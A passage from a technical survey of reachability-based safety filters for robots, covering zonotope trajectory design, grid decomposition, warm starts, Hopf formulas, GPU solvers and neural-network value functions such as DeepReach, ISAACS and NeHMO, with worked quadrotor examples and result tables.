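where c is the centre and the arrows g₁ to gₙ are its *generators*. Two generators in a plane produce a parallelogram, and a third usually makes it a hexagon. To add one zonotope to another, a computer adds the centres and joins the lists of generators.

A single zonotope can link positions to parameters. For the braking robot after one second, with k between 0 and 5 m/s, the zonotope is centred at a position of 2.5 metres and a speed of 2.5 m/s. The generator (2.5, 2.5) covers the choice of speed, and a second generator, (0.1, 0), covers the tracking error. Choosing k = 2 m/s fixes the first generator's coefficient at −0.2 and leaves positions from 1.9 to 2.1 metres. This operation, called *slicing*, is fast enough to repeat for thousands of candidate plans. The quadrotor's program tested about 10,000 in 50 to 150 milliseconds of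 its 0.75-second planning time.

In 500 simulated worlds with 120 random obstacles each, the quadrotor flew at up to 5 m/s and never crashed. It reached the goal in 84.8 per cent of worlds when the program allowed for an error of 0.1 metres everywhere, and in 91.2 per cent when the allowance depended on the trajectory. Some worlds may have had no route to the goal.

The proof of safety assumes that the tracking error never exceeds its allowance, but Kousik and colleagues estimated that allowance by simulating sample manoeuvres. They chose extreme combinations of speeds, which they had shown to produce the largest error only in a simplified linear model. The sensor range is also a weak point. According to the paper, it must exceed the length of the longest trajectory plus the distance covered while planning. At 5 m/s that total is 13.75 metres (10 plus 3.75), but the simulated sensor reached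 only 12 metres, which Kousik and colleagues considered sufficient.

#### A learner that chooses trajectories

A reinforcement learner can also choose the parameters. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2021) let a learner propose a trajectory and checked it against the reachable set. If the proposal was unsafe, the program sampled other parameters and used the safe sample closest to the proposal. If no sample was safe, the robot followed its previous plan to a stop.

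The learner still learned from its unsafe proposals. The program recorded each proposal with what the robot then did, and the reward could include a penalty for the size of the correction. This treats the safety layer as part of the robot's environment, as in the earlier argument for optimal learning under a filter.

Shao and colleagues tested the layer in simulation on a car covering 500 metres of road with obstacles and a drone in a cluttered 100-metre tunnel. After training, each controller made 500 attempts at each task:

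| Controller | Car reached goal | Car crashed | Drone reached goal | Drone crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner with safety layer | 100% | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| Same, with a short list of allowed plans | 88.0% | 0% | 71.8% | 0% |
| Learner without safety layer | 82.4% | 17.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Trajectory design with a hand-tuned route planner | 90.2% | 0% | 76.2% | 0% |
| Trajectory design optimising the learner's reward | 42.8% | 0% | 58.6% | 0% |

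In all other attempts the vehicle stopped safely. The layer also prevented every collision during training, whereas the learner without it crashed in 40.2 per cent of episodes.

The unprotected drone is a poor baseline because its reward fell for as long as it stayed in the tunnel, so it learned to crash quickly. The hand-tuned planner is a fairer comparison. The protected learner reached the goal more often than the planner on both tasks, although the planner earned a slightly higher average reward with the drone. The drone's learner also relied heavily on the layer, with an intervention rate of 90.6 per cent compared with 3.3 per cent for the car.

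Checking and correcting a plan took an average of 0.06 seconds for the car and 0.22 seconds for the drone, well within their respective limits of 2 seconds and 1 second. The tracking error was again estimated from sampled extremes, and the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The experiments had only stationary obstacles. Traffic would require predictions of its motion, as it does for FaSTrack. Shao and colleagues note that the method can extend to robot arms with several links, where the reachable set has to cover every link instead of a single rigid body.

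Unlike the zonotope filter of Hadjiloizou and colleagues, a reachable set computed in advance cannot use a disturbance bound that changes with the wind.

### Choosing a method

The times in this table come from different computers and tasks, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | Vehicle in the examples | Main source of excess margin | Model required | Computation while moving |
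| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaSTrack on a grid | Car, 5 variables; quadrotor, 10 in separate groups | Planned point assumed to flee | Any known equations | Table look-up, plus 5 to 370 ms for a simple planner |
| Sum-of-squares bound | Aeroplane, 8 variables | Same, plus polynomial approximation | Polynomial equations | About 100 ms to plan |
| Contraction tube | Quadrotor, 6 to 10 variables | One worst-case tube for all trajectories | Known equations; the adaptive version tolerates uncertainty | 3.5 ms per correction, 350 ms per adjustment, plus the initial plan |
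| Funnel library | Small fixed-wing aeroplane | Outer approximation; limited choice of manoeuvres | Polynomial equations, with bounded errors | Search through stored funnels |
| Trajectory design | Quadrotor, 12 variables | Outer approximation; every plan must end safely | A model accurate enough to simulate tracking errors | 60 to 220 ms with a learner |

For a vehicle with four or five state variables, a grid gives the tightest bound for any planner that uses the simple model. If the grid is too large, the choice depends mostly on the planner. An existing planner that treats the vehicle as a point can use a sum-of-squares bound as is. A contraction tube is usually narrower, but it requires a planner whose trajectories satisfy the vehicle's full dynamics. Trajectory design handled the largest model of the five, but its published error allowances are based on samples, so an engineer who needs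 a proof would first have to bound the tracking error another way.

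## Cutting the cost of computation in high dimensions

A grid stores a value for every combination of the state variables, so each added variable multiplies the grid's size. With 100 points per variable, four variables need 10⁸ points, six need 10¹² and ten need 10²⁰. The table shows the memory and computing time these grids require, assuming four bytes per point and about 30 million points per second. Weekly and Bayen reached that rate on their largest four-variable problem.

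| State variables | Example | Grid points | Memory | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Quadrotor, one horizontal direction | 10⁸ | 400 MB | 3 seconds |
| 6 | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 10¹² | 4 TB | 9 hours |
| 10 | Quadrotor near hover | 10²⁰ | 400 million TB | 100,000 years |

The times are underestimates, because each point takes more work when there are more variables. A computer with a thousand times the speed and memory could handle only one more variable. Coarser grids don't help enough either. With 10 points per variable, a ten-variable grid still has 10¹⁰ points, and neighbouring positions in a 5-metre room would be more than half a metre apart.

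### Splitting the state into groups

Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, divide a model into *self-contained subsystems*. These are groups of variables whose rates of change depend only on the group's own variables and on the inputs. A variable may belong to more than one group. For example, a car driving at a constant speed v has two position variables and a heading θ:

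ṗ₁ = v·cos θ, ṗ₂ = v·sin θ, θ̇ = u

The positions p₁ and p₂ don't affect each other, so (p₁, θ) and (p₂, θ) are self-contained groups of variables. With 251 points per variable, solving the full problem took about 80 minutes. Solving the two groups took 30 seconds and gave indistinguishable results.

The ten-variable quadrotor used to test FaSTrack splits into three groups. Each horizontal direction has a position p, a speed v, a tilt θ and a variable ω for the tilt rate, with

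ṗ = v, v̇ = g·tan θ + d, θ̇ = ω − 8θ, ω̇ = 10S − 10θ

where S is the commanded tilt. The third group consists of height and vertical speed, which depend on thrust. At 100 points per variable, the grid shrinks from 10²⁰ points to about 200 million.

To keep this quadrotor inside a room, the engineer computes a value function for each group and takes the smallest of the three values at each state. The result is exact because each direction has its own command, so the quadrotor can take the best action in all three at once.

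The dynamics of a real quadrotor separate less cleanly than those of the model. In the model, a 14° tilt produces a sideways acceleration of 2.4 m/s² whatever the thrust, but on a real quadrotor at 60 per cent of hovering thrust it produces only 1.4 m/s². The disturbance bound has to cover the difference, which makes the safe set smaller.

#### When the groups give the right answer

Whether recombining the groups is exact depends on what counts as a failure and on which inputs the groups share:

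| Failure occurs when | Nothing shared except state variables | Shared disturbance | Shared control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one group fails, as with the walls of a room | Exact | Exact or cautious | May miss dangerous states |
| All groups fail at the same moment, as with a box-shaped obstacle | Exact or cautious | Exact or cautious | Exact or cautious |

The first row takes the smallest of the groups' values, and the second takes the largest.

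A shared disturbance can make the result too cautious because the computation for each group assumes the gust that is worst for that group, and a single gust may not be the worst for every group.

A shared control is more dangerous, as with the car that could avoid either of two obstacles but not both. Chen and colleagues also split a six-variable model of a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane into horizontal and vertical groups, which both include the tilt and depend on the same two rotors. If the quadrotor is falling towards the floor while drifting towards a wall, tilting can avoid the wall in the horizontal group, and staying upright at full thrust can stop the fall in the vertical group, but there may be no command that does both.

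*Synthesizing Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for High-Dimensional Systems Using System Decomposition* (2024) presents a check for such conflicts in the related problem of bringing a system to rest at a chosen state. The method records which commands are acceptable for each group. If the groups always share an acceptable command, recombining them is exact.

With a box-shaped obstacle, the vehicle needs to miss the box along only one axis, so the groups' commands cannot conflict. If one group can stay clear for the whole period, the vehicle is safe. This rule excludes some safe paths. For example, a vehicle driving past a box may be clear along the first axis while approaching and along the second while alongside, so it never touches the box even though neither group stays clear throughout.

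Chen and colleagues try to remove this caution by computing the dangerous states for each instant separately, which is exact even with a shared control, and then merging the results. They state that the merged set is the complete dangerous set if the set for every instant contains at least one state.

That condition is too weak. Suppose a vehicle is 2 metres from a wall that is 1 metre thick, and it can drive forwards at any speed from 1 to 2 m/s but cannot stop. It will hit the wall within 2 seconds. But at no single instant does every choice of speed put it inside the wall, because a vehicle at top speed would have passed through after 1.5 seconds, before one at the lowest speed arrived. The merged set therefore leaves out this starting state. If the wall is thicker elsewhere, the set for each instant still contains some states, so the stated condition holds. For a safety filter, the cautious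 rule is the better choice.

Many models have no self-contained groups of variables. An engineer can still split these models by treating each group's missing variables as disturbances, but this can make the result very cautious.

### Starting from the old safe set

When the wind or the vehicle's mass changes, the old value function is often close to the new one. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues start the new calculation from the old value function instead of the constraint function l, a method they call *warm starting* (*Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, 2019).

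With a starting function w, the calculation scores a flight by the lowest l along the way or the value of w at the final state, whichever is smaller. Raising w therefore never lowers the result. After the first step, no value is above l, so a warm start never gives a higher value than the ordinary calculation, and the new safe set may be too small but not too large.

The result is exact if the starting function w is at least as high as the correct new value function everywhere. Starting from the correct function would leave it unchanged, so starting higher cannot give a result below it, and the previous argument shows that the result cannot be above it. The old value function meets this condition whenever a larger failure set, a larger disturbance bound, or weaker control has made the problem harder.

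If the problem has become easier, the old values are too low and have to rise. Herbert and colleagues found that they usually rise to the correct solution, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, a calculation that starts from the same very low value everywhere stays there, because a constant has no slope for the controls to act on. In the version of the equation given earlier, with a zero in the minimum, V can never rise, so the calculation would return the old safe set. Weekly and Bayen's solver has the same restriction.

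In an easier problem, the vehicle can use every intermediate result because each one is conservative, but in a harder problem these results are still too optimistic, so the vehicle has to wait for the calculation to finish.

Warm starting does not always save time. For a vehicle on a line, recomputing the solution after the disturbance bound increased took 7.7 seconds with a warm start and 21.4 without. When the change was reversed, it took 11.7 seconds with a warm start and 6.0 without. For the ten-variable quadrotor, split into its three groups, recomputing for a 5 per cent increase in mass and stronger wind took 2.8 hours with a warm start and 3.7 without. When the mass and wind decreased, the two methods took almost the same time. Adding a discount term makes the solution independent of the starting function, but the discounted calculation had not converged after 18 hours.

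### Solving a coarse grid first

The starting function can also come from a coarser grid. The program solves the problem there first, transfers the result to the fine grid and continues. In a four-variable problem, halving the number of points per variable leaves a sixteenth of the points and allows a time step twice as long, so the coarse solve takes about 1/32 of the work. The warm-start theorem covers this case too, so errors in the coarse solution cannot make the final set too large, apart from the fine grid's own numerical error.

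In their 2021 study, Herbert and colleagues combined all three techniques for a quadrotor in unknown wind. The table shows how long a 2015 laptop took to update the safe set after a Gaussian process had produced a new disturbance bound:

| Method | Two horizontal groups | Vertical group | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups only | 11,287 s | 1.1 s | 3.1 hours |
| Groups and warm start | 1,327 s | 0.4 s | 22 minutes |
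| Groups, warm start and coarse grid | 123 s | 0.3 s | 2 minutes |

Together, warm starting and the coarse grid made the update about 92 times faster. The first safe set had no earlier set to start from, so only the coarse grid could speed it up. Computing that first set took just under 5 minutes instead of about 3.2 hours, summed over the separate groups.

Herbert and colleagues then ran the whole system in simulation. The quadrotor was flying a figure of eight when wind entered from one corner of the room, with an average push of up to 3.9 m/s² at the edge. The filter confined the vehicle to an inner layer of the old safe set until the new one was ready. Updates took an average of 207 seconds, which is longer than in the table and a long time for a small quadrotor whose battery lasts only a few minutes.

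They also repeated the vertical experiment of Fisac and colleagues in simulation, with an off-policy learner that learned to follow its reference path reasonably well in about 15 minutes. When a simulated fan started, the update took 0.71 seconds instead of 2.43. The faster update made little difference to the flight, because collecting the data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the time. In the new model, the fan pushed the vehicle away from the floor, so the filter let it fly low again.

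### Computing the value at one state

A safety filter needs only the value and slope of V at the vehicle's current state. For some problems, the *Hopf formula* gives both without a grid. Darbon and Osher turned this classical formula into a practical numerical method in *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2016).

The formula applies if the vehicle's rate of change f depends only on the control and the disturbance, not on the state. The margin function l also has to be convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The distance to a round obstacle is an example. The margin after T seconds is then

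V(x) = max over p of { p·x − l\*(p) + T·(max over u, min over d of p·f(u, d)) }

where l\*(p) is the largest value of p·y − l(y) over all states y. The list p has one number for each state variable, so a ten-variable problem becomes a search over ten numbers. The best p is also the slope of V, which determines the safe control.

Suppose a robot on a line is 3 metres from the centre of an obstacle that extends 1 metre each way. It can move at 0.5 m/s, but a drift of up to 0.8 m/s can push it towards the obstacle. Here l\*(p) is 1 for p between −1 and 1 and infinite otherwise, so the margin after 2 seconds is the largest value of

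3p − 1 − 0.6·|p|

V is 1.4 metres, at p = 1. This can be checked directly, since the drift gains 0.3 m/s on the robot and brings it 0.6 metres closer. If the search stopped early at p = 0.5, it would give a margin of 0.2 metres. An incomplete search always underestimates V, which is cautious when the task is to avoid something.

For linear models, a change of coordinates removes the dependence on the state, and the term with T becomes an integral over time. Bansal and colleagues note that any standard optimisation algorithm can do the search. *State-Augmented Linear Games with Antagonistic Error for High-Dimensional, Nonlinear Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) reports that researchers have solved linear problems with as many as 4,096 state variables in milliseconds.

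But the basic formula gives the margin at only one chosen time, and the thin-wall example shows why checking each time separately is not enough for safety.

#### Linear envelopes for nonlinear models

Most vehicles are nonlinear, but a linear model may be close enough if the calculation allows for its error. Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024), in *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, treat that error as a second disturbance. They first use a fast method to compute an overestimate of the region containing every path that could lead to the failure set. They find the largest difference between the linear and nonlinear models in that region, then let an imaginary opponent add any error up to that size. They prove that the resulting value never exceeds the true one in avoidance problems, so every state it marks as safe at the final time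 is safe then.

For the quadrotor's horizontal motion, the linear model replaces g·tan θ with g·θ. If the tilt stays within 14°, the error is at most 0.05 m/s², which has little effect. At 45° the error is 2.1 m/s², more than the disturbance bound in the first example, where a quadrotor flies between a floor and a ceiling.

Sharpless and colleagues compared the method with a grid solution on a two-variable oscillator and also applied it to a five-car pursuit game with 15 state variables, far too many for a grid. They acknowledge that the envelopes become too cautious over long periods or for strongly nonlinear models.

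Their second paper reduces this caution by adding state variables. Suppose a model contains the square of a variable x that decays as ẋ = −x. The new variable y = x² satisfies ẏ = −2y, so the model becomes linear. If a control u is added, so that ẋ = −x + u, then ẏ gains the nonlinear term 2xu. The imaginary opponent has to cover only the remaining error. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) develops a related change of coordinates for nonlinear systems with an opponent.

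### Recomputing the set inside the control loop

Weekly and Bayen keep the full grid and make the calculation fast enough to repeat while the robot moves. They ran their solver, which handles up to four state variables, on an RTX 4000 Ada, a workstation graphics card, and on a Jetson AGX Thor, a smaller computer designed for robots. The rates below are complete recalculations per second in single precision:

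| Benchmark | Points per variable | Workstation card | Robot computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle in steady wind, 2 variables | 200 | 147 | 54 |
| Vehicle in wind that varies by place, 2 variables | 200 | 74 | 27 |
| Two-aircraft pursuit, 3 variables | 51 | 112 | 35 |
| Two-aircraft pursuit, 3 variables | 101 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Two-vehicle pursuit, 4 variables | 31 | 61 | 19 |
| Two-vehicle pursuit, 4 variables | 51 | 4.5 | not reported |

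Much of the speed comes from organising the calculation around the hardware. The grids for fast updates are small enough to stay in the graphics card's cache, and the program combines the operations for each part of a time step into one pass. Single precision made the program 21 to 33 times faster than double precision. Both precisions gave the same unsafe set in problems with two and three variables, and the sets differed in at most 0.1 per cent of their cells with four.

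The main compromise is resolution. Thirty-one grid points across a 5-metre room are 17 centimetres apart, so the one-cell margin suggested earlier would remove that much usable space at each wall. Going from 31 to 51 points reduces the margin to 10 centimetres but makes the four-variable calculation 13.5 times slower.

The solver could also work on separate groups of variables. If each horizontal group of the ten-variable quadrotor took as long as the four-variable benchmark, the workstation card could update both groups in about 33 milliseconds with 31 points per variable, or 0.44 seconds with 51. Weekly and Bayen did not test this.

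Weekly and Bayen tested the solver in closed loop by simulating six quadcopters fighting wildfires in a region 20 kilometres square. Ten times a second, the solver used the current wind to calculate which quadcopter could reach each place first, and which places none could reach within 10 minutes. It used a simpler numerical scheme with 200 points per side, about 100 metres apart. Each update took 4 milliseconds on the workstation card and about 10 on the robot computer, which drew 31 watts. The fleet put out all three simulated fires. The solver kept up with changing conditions in this simulation, but it was used to dispatch vehicles, not to prevent crashes. Weekly and Bayen leave a closed-loop test of the solver as a safety filter to future work.

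A vehicle still needs a cautious disturbance bound even if its safe set can be updated quickly. The example quadrotor, 0.7 metres above the floor and falling at 2 m/s, can stop in time under a bound of ±1.5 m/s² but not under ±3 m/s². If the wind suddenly doubled, the quadrotor would already be outside the new safe set, even if a solver could compute that set within milliseconds.

### Systems beyond these methods

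A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸ grid points. Moving one joint affects the forces on the others, so the state variables can't be split into self-contained groups. Large movements also make a linear model inaccurate, and the imaginary opponent may become so strong that no safe state remains.

Aerobatic quadrotors have similar problems because they tilt steeply and use the same rotors to control height and sideways motion. Walking robots add another difficulty because each footstep changes the forces abruptly, whereas the theory behind these methods assumes that the rates of change vary smoothly enough with the state. A warm start or a faster graphics card helps only if the grid fits in memory. For systems with more than four variables that do not separate, Weekly and Bayen point to learned approximations of the value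 function.

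## Approximating the safe set with a neural network

A neural network replaces the grid's table of values with a formula that computes the value at any state from adjustable constants called weights. The number of weights it needs depends on how complicated the value function is, not directly on the number of variables, so a network can handle robot arms and walking robots that have too many variables for a grid. But its values contain errors, and the engineer usually doesn't know which states they affect.

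There are two main ways to train such a network. One adjusts the weights until the network satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, and the other uses reinforcement learning to estimate the values from simulated motion.

### Training on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

Ordinary training needs examples with correct answers, and nobody can compute those for a problem with nine state variables. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, used the equation itself as the test. Their network takes a state x and a time t and returns a value V(x, t). Software can differentiate the network at any sampled state, insert the slopes into the equation and measure how far the result is from zero. The loss that training reduces is

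|V(x, T) − l(x)| + λ·|min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d of ∇V·f }|

The first part applies only to samples at the final time T, when V must equal the present margin l. The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two parts.

The vertical quadrotor shows why the loss needs both. The table evaluates three candidate functions at half a metre above the floor and a 2 m/s fall:

| Candidate | Error at the final time | Error in the equation |
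| --- | --- | --- |
| V = l, which ignores the motion | 0 | 2 |
| V = −1 everywhere | 1.5 | 0 |
| The true value function | 0 | 0 |

The first candidate fails because its value should be dropping at 2 metres per second. The second is one of the uninformative constant solutions, and only the final-time condition rules it out.

Training starts at the final time and works backwards, like the grid calculation. For the first 10,000 rounds, Bansal and Tomlin trained the network only on the known values at the final time. Over the next 100,000 rounds, they gradually extended the samples to earlier times, so that each new stretch built on values the network had already learned. Each round used about 65,000 random states.

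The choice of activation function, the simple curve that each unit of the network applies to its input, matters because both the loss and the safe control depend on the slopes of the network's output. The common ReLU function consists of two straight lines, so a ReLU network has constant slopes within each small region and represents changing slopes badly. Bansal and Tomlin used sine waves, whose slopes are also smooth waves. On a standard pursuit game between two vehicles, networks with ReLU and two other common functions had errors about ten times as large as those of the sine network.

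That game has three state variables and a known solution. The sine network misclassified 0.43 per cent of the volume and took 16 hours to train. Weekly and Bayen's grid solver recomputes a three-variable pursuit problem about ten times a second, so the network has no advantage at this size. Its advantage appears with more variables. When Bansal and Tomlin described the same game with six variables, three for each vehicle, training took 17 hours and accuracy was almost the same.

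In one nine-variable example, two evaders try to avoid each other and a pursuer, which tries to cause a collision. The variables are each vehicle's two position coordinates and heading. Engineers had usually solved such problems one pair of vehicles at a time and combined the results, but this misses states in which an evader can escape the pursuer only by hitting the other evader. Training the network on the joint problem took 20 hours, and the trained network identified these unsafe states. In a simulation that started from one of them, the pursuer forced the two evaders to collide with each other. In another that started just outside the unsafe region, both evaders narrowly escaped.

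These simulations are weaker evidence than the three-variable test, because there is no exact nine-variable solution to compare them with. Bansal and Tomlin cautioned that prediction errors make a theoretical safety guarantee difficult. They also expected the method to work only for high-dimensional problems whose value function has a simpler underlying structure.

### Learning the value from simulated motion

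Reinforcement learning does not need the equations of motion, only a simulator or recorded data. It starts from the earlier rule for splitting off a short first step. If x′ is the state one step after x, the rule reads

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over d of V(x′) }

The natural approach is to start with a guess for V and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this update is not a *contraction*, meaning that it does not always bring two guesses closer together. Two guesses that differ by a metre may still differ by a metre after any number of replacements.

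Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With a disturbance included, the equation becomes

V(x) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{ l(x), max over u, min over d of V(x′) }

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Taking a maximum or minimum never increases the largest difference between two guesses, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. Every update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves the same result for a function Q(x, u), which gives a value for each pair of state and command.

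#### One update with numbers

Take the quadrotor half a metre above the floor and falling at 2 m/s, with a time step of 0.05 seconds. Suppose the current guess for V is simply the height. The next state depends on the thrust and the disturbance:

| Thrust | Height after one step, disturbance −1.5 m/s² | Height after one step, disturbance +1.5 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 0.404 m | 0.408 m |
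| Off | 0.386 m | 0.390 m |

The worst disturbance is downward in both rows, and full thrust gives the better of the two worst cases, 0.404. With γ = 0.9, the new target is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × min{0.5, 0.404} = 0.414 metres

Training usually moves the stored value only part of the way, to reduce the effect of noise. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value at this state drops from 0.5 to 0.491.

The discount also has a cost. The discounted equation gives extra weight to the present margin, which is never smaller than the worst margin to come, so its solution can only be too high. The true value in this state, as found earlier, is −0.07 metres. The next table gives the exact solution of the discounted equation for the same state, and the number of updates that guarantees a 99 per cent reduction in the initial error:

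| Discount factor γ | Value at this state | Updates needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | +0.12 m | 44 |
| 0.95 | +0.04 m | 90 |
| 0.99 | −0.05 m | 459 |
| 0.999 | −0.07 m | 4,603 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.95 or below, even a perfectly trained network would classify this state as safe. Engineers start with a low γ and raise it towards 1 during training. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* also describes an alternative equation that provably converges faster.

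Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues checked the values they learned against analytic and numerical solutions for small problems. They then learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

#### Training an opponent

In the quadrotor example, one can try every extreme combination of thrust and disturbance. For a robot with many motors, *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains an opponent instead. A critic network learns the value from simulated games between two other networks. One learns to choose controls that raise the critic's estimate, and the other learns to choose disturbances that lower it. *ISAACS* also keeps a leaderboard by playing different controllers and disturbances against each other, which guards against a controller that has only learned to beat its latest opponent.

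The result depends on how well the opponent learns. If the quadrotor's opponent never learned to push down harder than 1 m/s², the critic's values would be based on braking at 4 m/s² instead of 3.5. The value half a metre above the floor, descending at 2 m/s, would then be zero instead of −0.07, and the filter would act too late against the full disturbance.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true worst-case disturbance on a grid. The learned safety policy usually kept the car safe. When the filter first checked each command with a forward reachable set, as described earlier, the car had no failures.

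*MADR* (2025) warns that ISAACS can be unstable or need a lot of data in complex problems. It uses DeepReach instead and guides its training with examples from model predictive control, in which the disturbance acts as an opponent. *MAGICS* (2024) keeps the three networks but accounts for how each one's learning affects the other two, and proves a convergence theorem for this version. In one example, the opponent tries to topple a simulated running robot with six controlled joints by applying torques to its paws.

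### From simulated cars to humanoids and robot arms

#### A tracking bound for every planner speed

Jeong and colleagues added the speed limits to the state as variables that never change, so that a single DeepReach network could handle different planner speeds in FaSTrack. This increased the number of state variables from four to six for a simulated car and from ten to thirteen for a quadcopter. Training took about 10 hours for the car and about 14 for the quadcopter. They kept the disturbance limits fixed, though these could in principle become inputs in the same way.

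During the run, the vehicle measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and picks the fastest planner whose tracking error bound is at most half that distance. The planned point is then at least as far from the obstacle as the vehicle can stray from it. By the earlier formula for the vehicle on a line, the planner may move at 0.61 m/s when the obstacle is half a metre away and at 1.31 m/s when it is 2 metres away.

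In 20 simulated runs of the car, the new method, the original FaSTrack and meta-planning all reached the goal every time without a collision. A sampling-based controller with no safety guarantee took about half as long on average as the new method, but it reached the goal in 65 per cent of runs and collided in the other 35 per cent. Twenty runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent. Jeong and colleagues found that the network's error bounds were larger than those from a grid, but they did not prove that this always holds.

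#### Predicting when a humanoid will fall

Each discounted update passes information back only one time step. In the quadrotor example, the lowest point is 11 steps away, so a correct value there needs 11 updates to affect the starting state. A walking robot's fall may develop over many more steps. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, 100 on average in its main setting. It includes the network's prediction for the last state only some of the time, and less often for longer stretches. This makes the update a contraction without discounting the value.

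They trained networks for a Unitree G1 humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom, which had to keep its balance on flat and rough ground and avoid moving obstacles. In simulation and on the real robot, the method predicted the edge of the safe set and the size of the margin more accurately than one-step training.

The network evaluates a single walking controller. A low value means that this controller will lose its balance, though a better one might recover. The network only warns of a fall, by turning a headlight red. The experiments therefore measure how well it predicts falls, not how many falls a filter would prevent.

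#### Several arms in one workspace

Robot arms that share a workspace can collide at any point along their length. *NeHMO* (Chen, Kingston and Qureshi, 2026) treats each pair of six-joint arms as a game with 12 state variables, in which one arm tries to hit the other, which tries to avoid it. Each arm plans its own motion, 0.1 seconds at a time. Each plan must end in a state from which the network predicts the arm could avoid every other arm for another 0.3 seconds.

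Separate software computes the present margin l from the shapes of the arms, and the network learns only the difference between V and l, so it does not have to learn those complicated shapes. A mirror image of two arms has the same value as the original, and training uses this symmetry to halve the number of samples.

In the tests, the arms had to reach randomly chosen positions. The table gives the percentage of trials in which all arms reached their goals, followed by the percentage with a collision. In the remaining trials the arms got stuck.

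| Planner | Two arms | Three arms | Five arms | Planning time, two arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeHMO | 92 / 2 | 86 / 5 | 66 / 8 | 36 ms |
| Same planner with ordinary DeepReach | 66 / 34 | – | – | 16 ms |
| Reinforcement learning | 79 / 13 | – | – | under 1 ms |
| CHOMP, which plans for all arms together | 86 / 14 | 68 / 32 | 32 / 68 | 570 ms |
| Ignoring the other arms | 66 / 34 | 59 / 41 | 38 / 62 | under 1 ms |

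The ordinary DeepReach network did no better than ignoring the other arm, even though the same training method had worked for vehicles with nine and ten variables. A method's success on one system is therefore a poor predictor of its success on another with a similar number of variables.

NeHMO's few collisions show that its worst-case game is only an approximation. The margin l also comes from a neural network, which adds a second source of error. With more than two arms, the pairwise values have the same weakness that Bansal and Tomlin found with three vehicles. NeHMO's paths are also about 27 per cent longer than CHOMP's because it plans for the worst case.

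In the hardest test, one arm used NeHMO while an arm of a different make moved straight to its goal. The routes were chosen so that the arms would always collide if both moved straight to their goals. With one arm using NeHMO, they collided in 39 per cent of trials. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because the arm without NeHMO could hit the other's fixed base. When both arms used NeHMO, they collided in 6 per cent of trials. Chen, Kingston and Qureshi also ran the system on two real arms.

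#### Navigation among unknown obstacles

The networks in Derajić's dissertation take the current observation as an input, so they can produce a new value function as soon as the robot observes a new arrangement of obstacles. Four of the five methods train the network on solutions computed on a grid. Two of these use the network as a barrier function in a filter, and two use it as a condition on the last state of a plan. Each pair has one method for stationary obstacles and one for moving obstacles. The fifth replaces the grid with a search through sequences of extreme commands, which extends the approach to 13 state variables.

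Several of these networks compute the margin l directly and subtract a learned, nonnegative correction. The value can never exceed the present margin, so the network never labels a position inside a detected obstacle as safe, even if it is poorly trained. It can still be wrong about whether the robot has room to stop. For the quadrotor half a metre up and falling at 2 m/s, the correction should be 0.57 metres. If the network returns 0.45, the state gets a value of +0.05 and is wrongly labelled safe.

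In simulations and in tests on ground and aerial robots, Derajić's methods avoided collisions better than methods based on distance alone or on hand-designed rules. The improvement was largest with moving obstacles and short planning horizons.

### When the network calls an unsafe state safe

Errors in V matter most where V is near zero. If the network's value is too low there, the robot loses some room to move, and if it is too high, the filter lets the robot into a state from which it may be unable to avoid a failure. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, call such a state *false-safe*. Ordinary training treats both errors alike, so they can occur anywhere along the edge of the safe set. A learner may also tend toward false-safe states, for example if flying close to the edge completes its task faster.

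A low average loss does not rule out such errors. Suppose a glider in a valley sinks at 2 m/s and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. The ground rises 1 metre for each metre from the centre line, so the glider's margin is y − x, where y is its height above the valley floor and x is its distance from the centre line. If it starts 1.5 metres directly above the centre line, it will hit the ground within 0.75 seconds, and its true value over a one-second horizon is −0.5 metres.

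Now consider the function

W = y − x − (time left)

W has the right values at the final time. Sinking reduces W by 2 each second, moving towards the centre adds 1, and the passing of time adds 1. These changes sum to zero, so W satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation everywhere except exactly above the centre line, where the glider can gain no more height by moving sideways. Yet W gives the doomed glider a value of +0.5 metres and wrongly marks every height from 1 to 2 metres above the centre line as safe.

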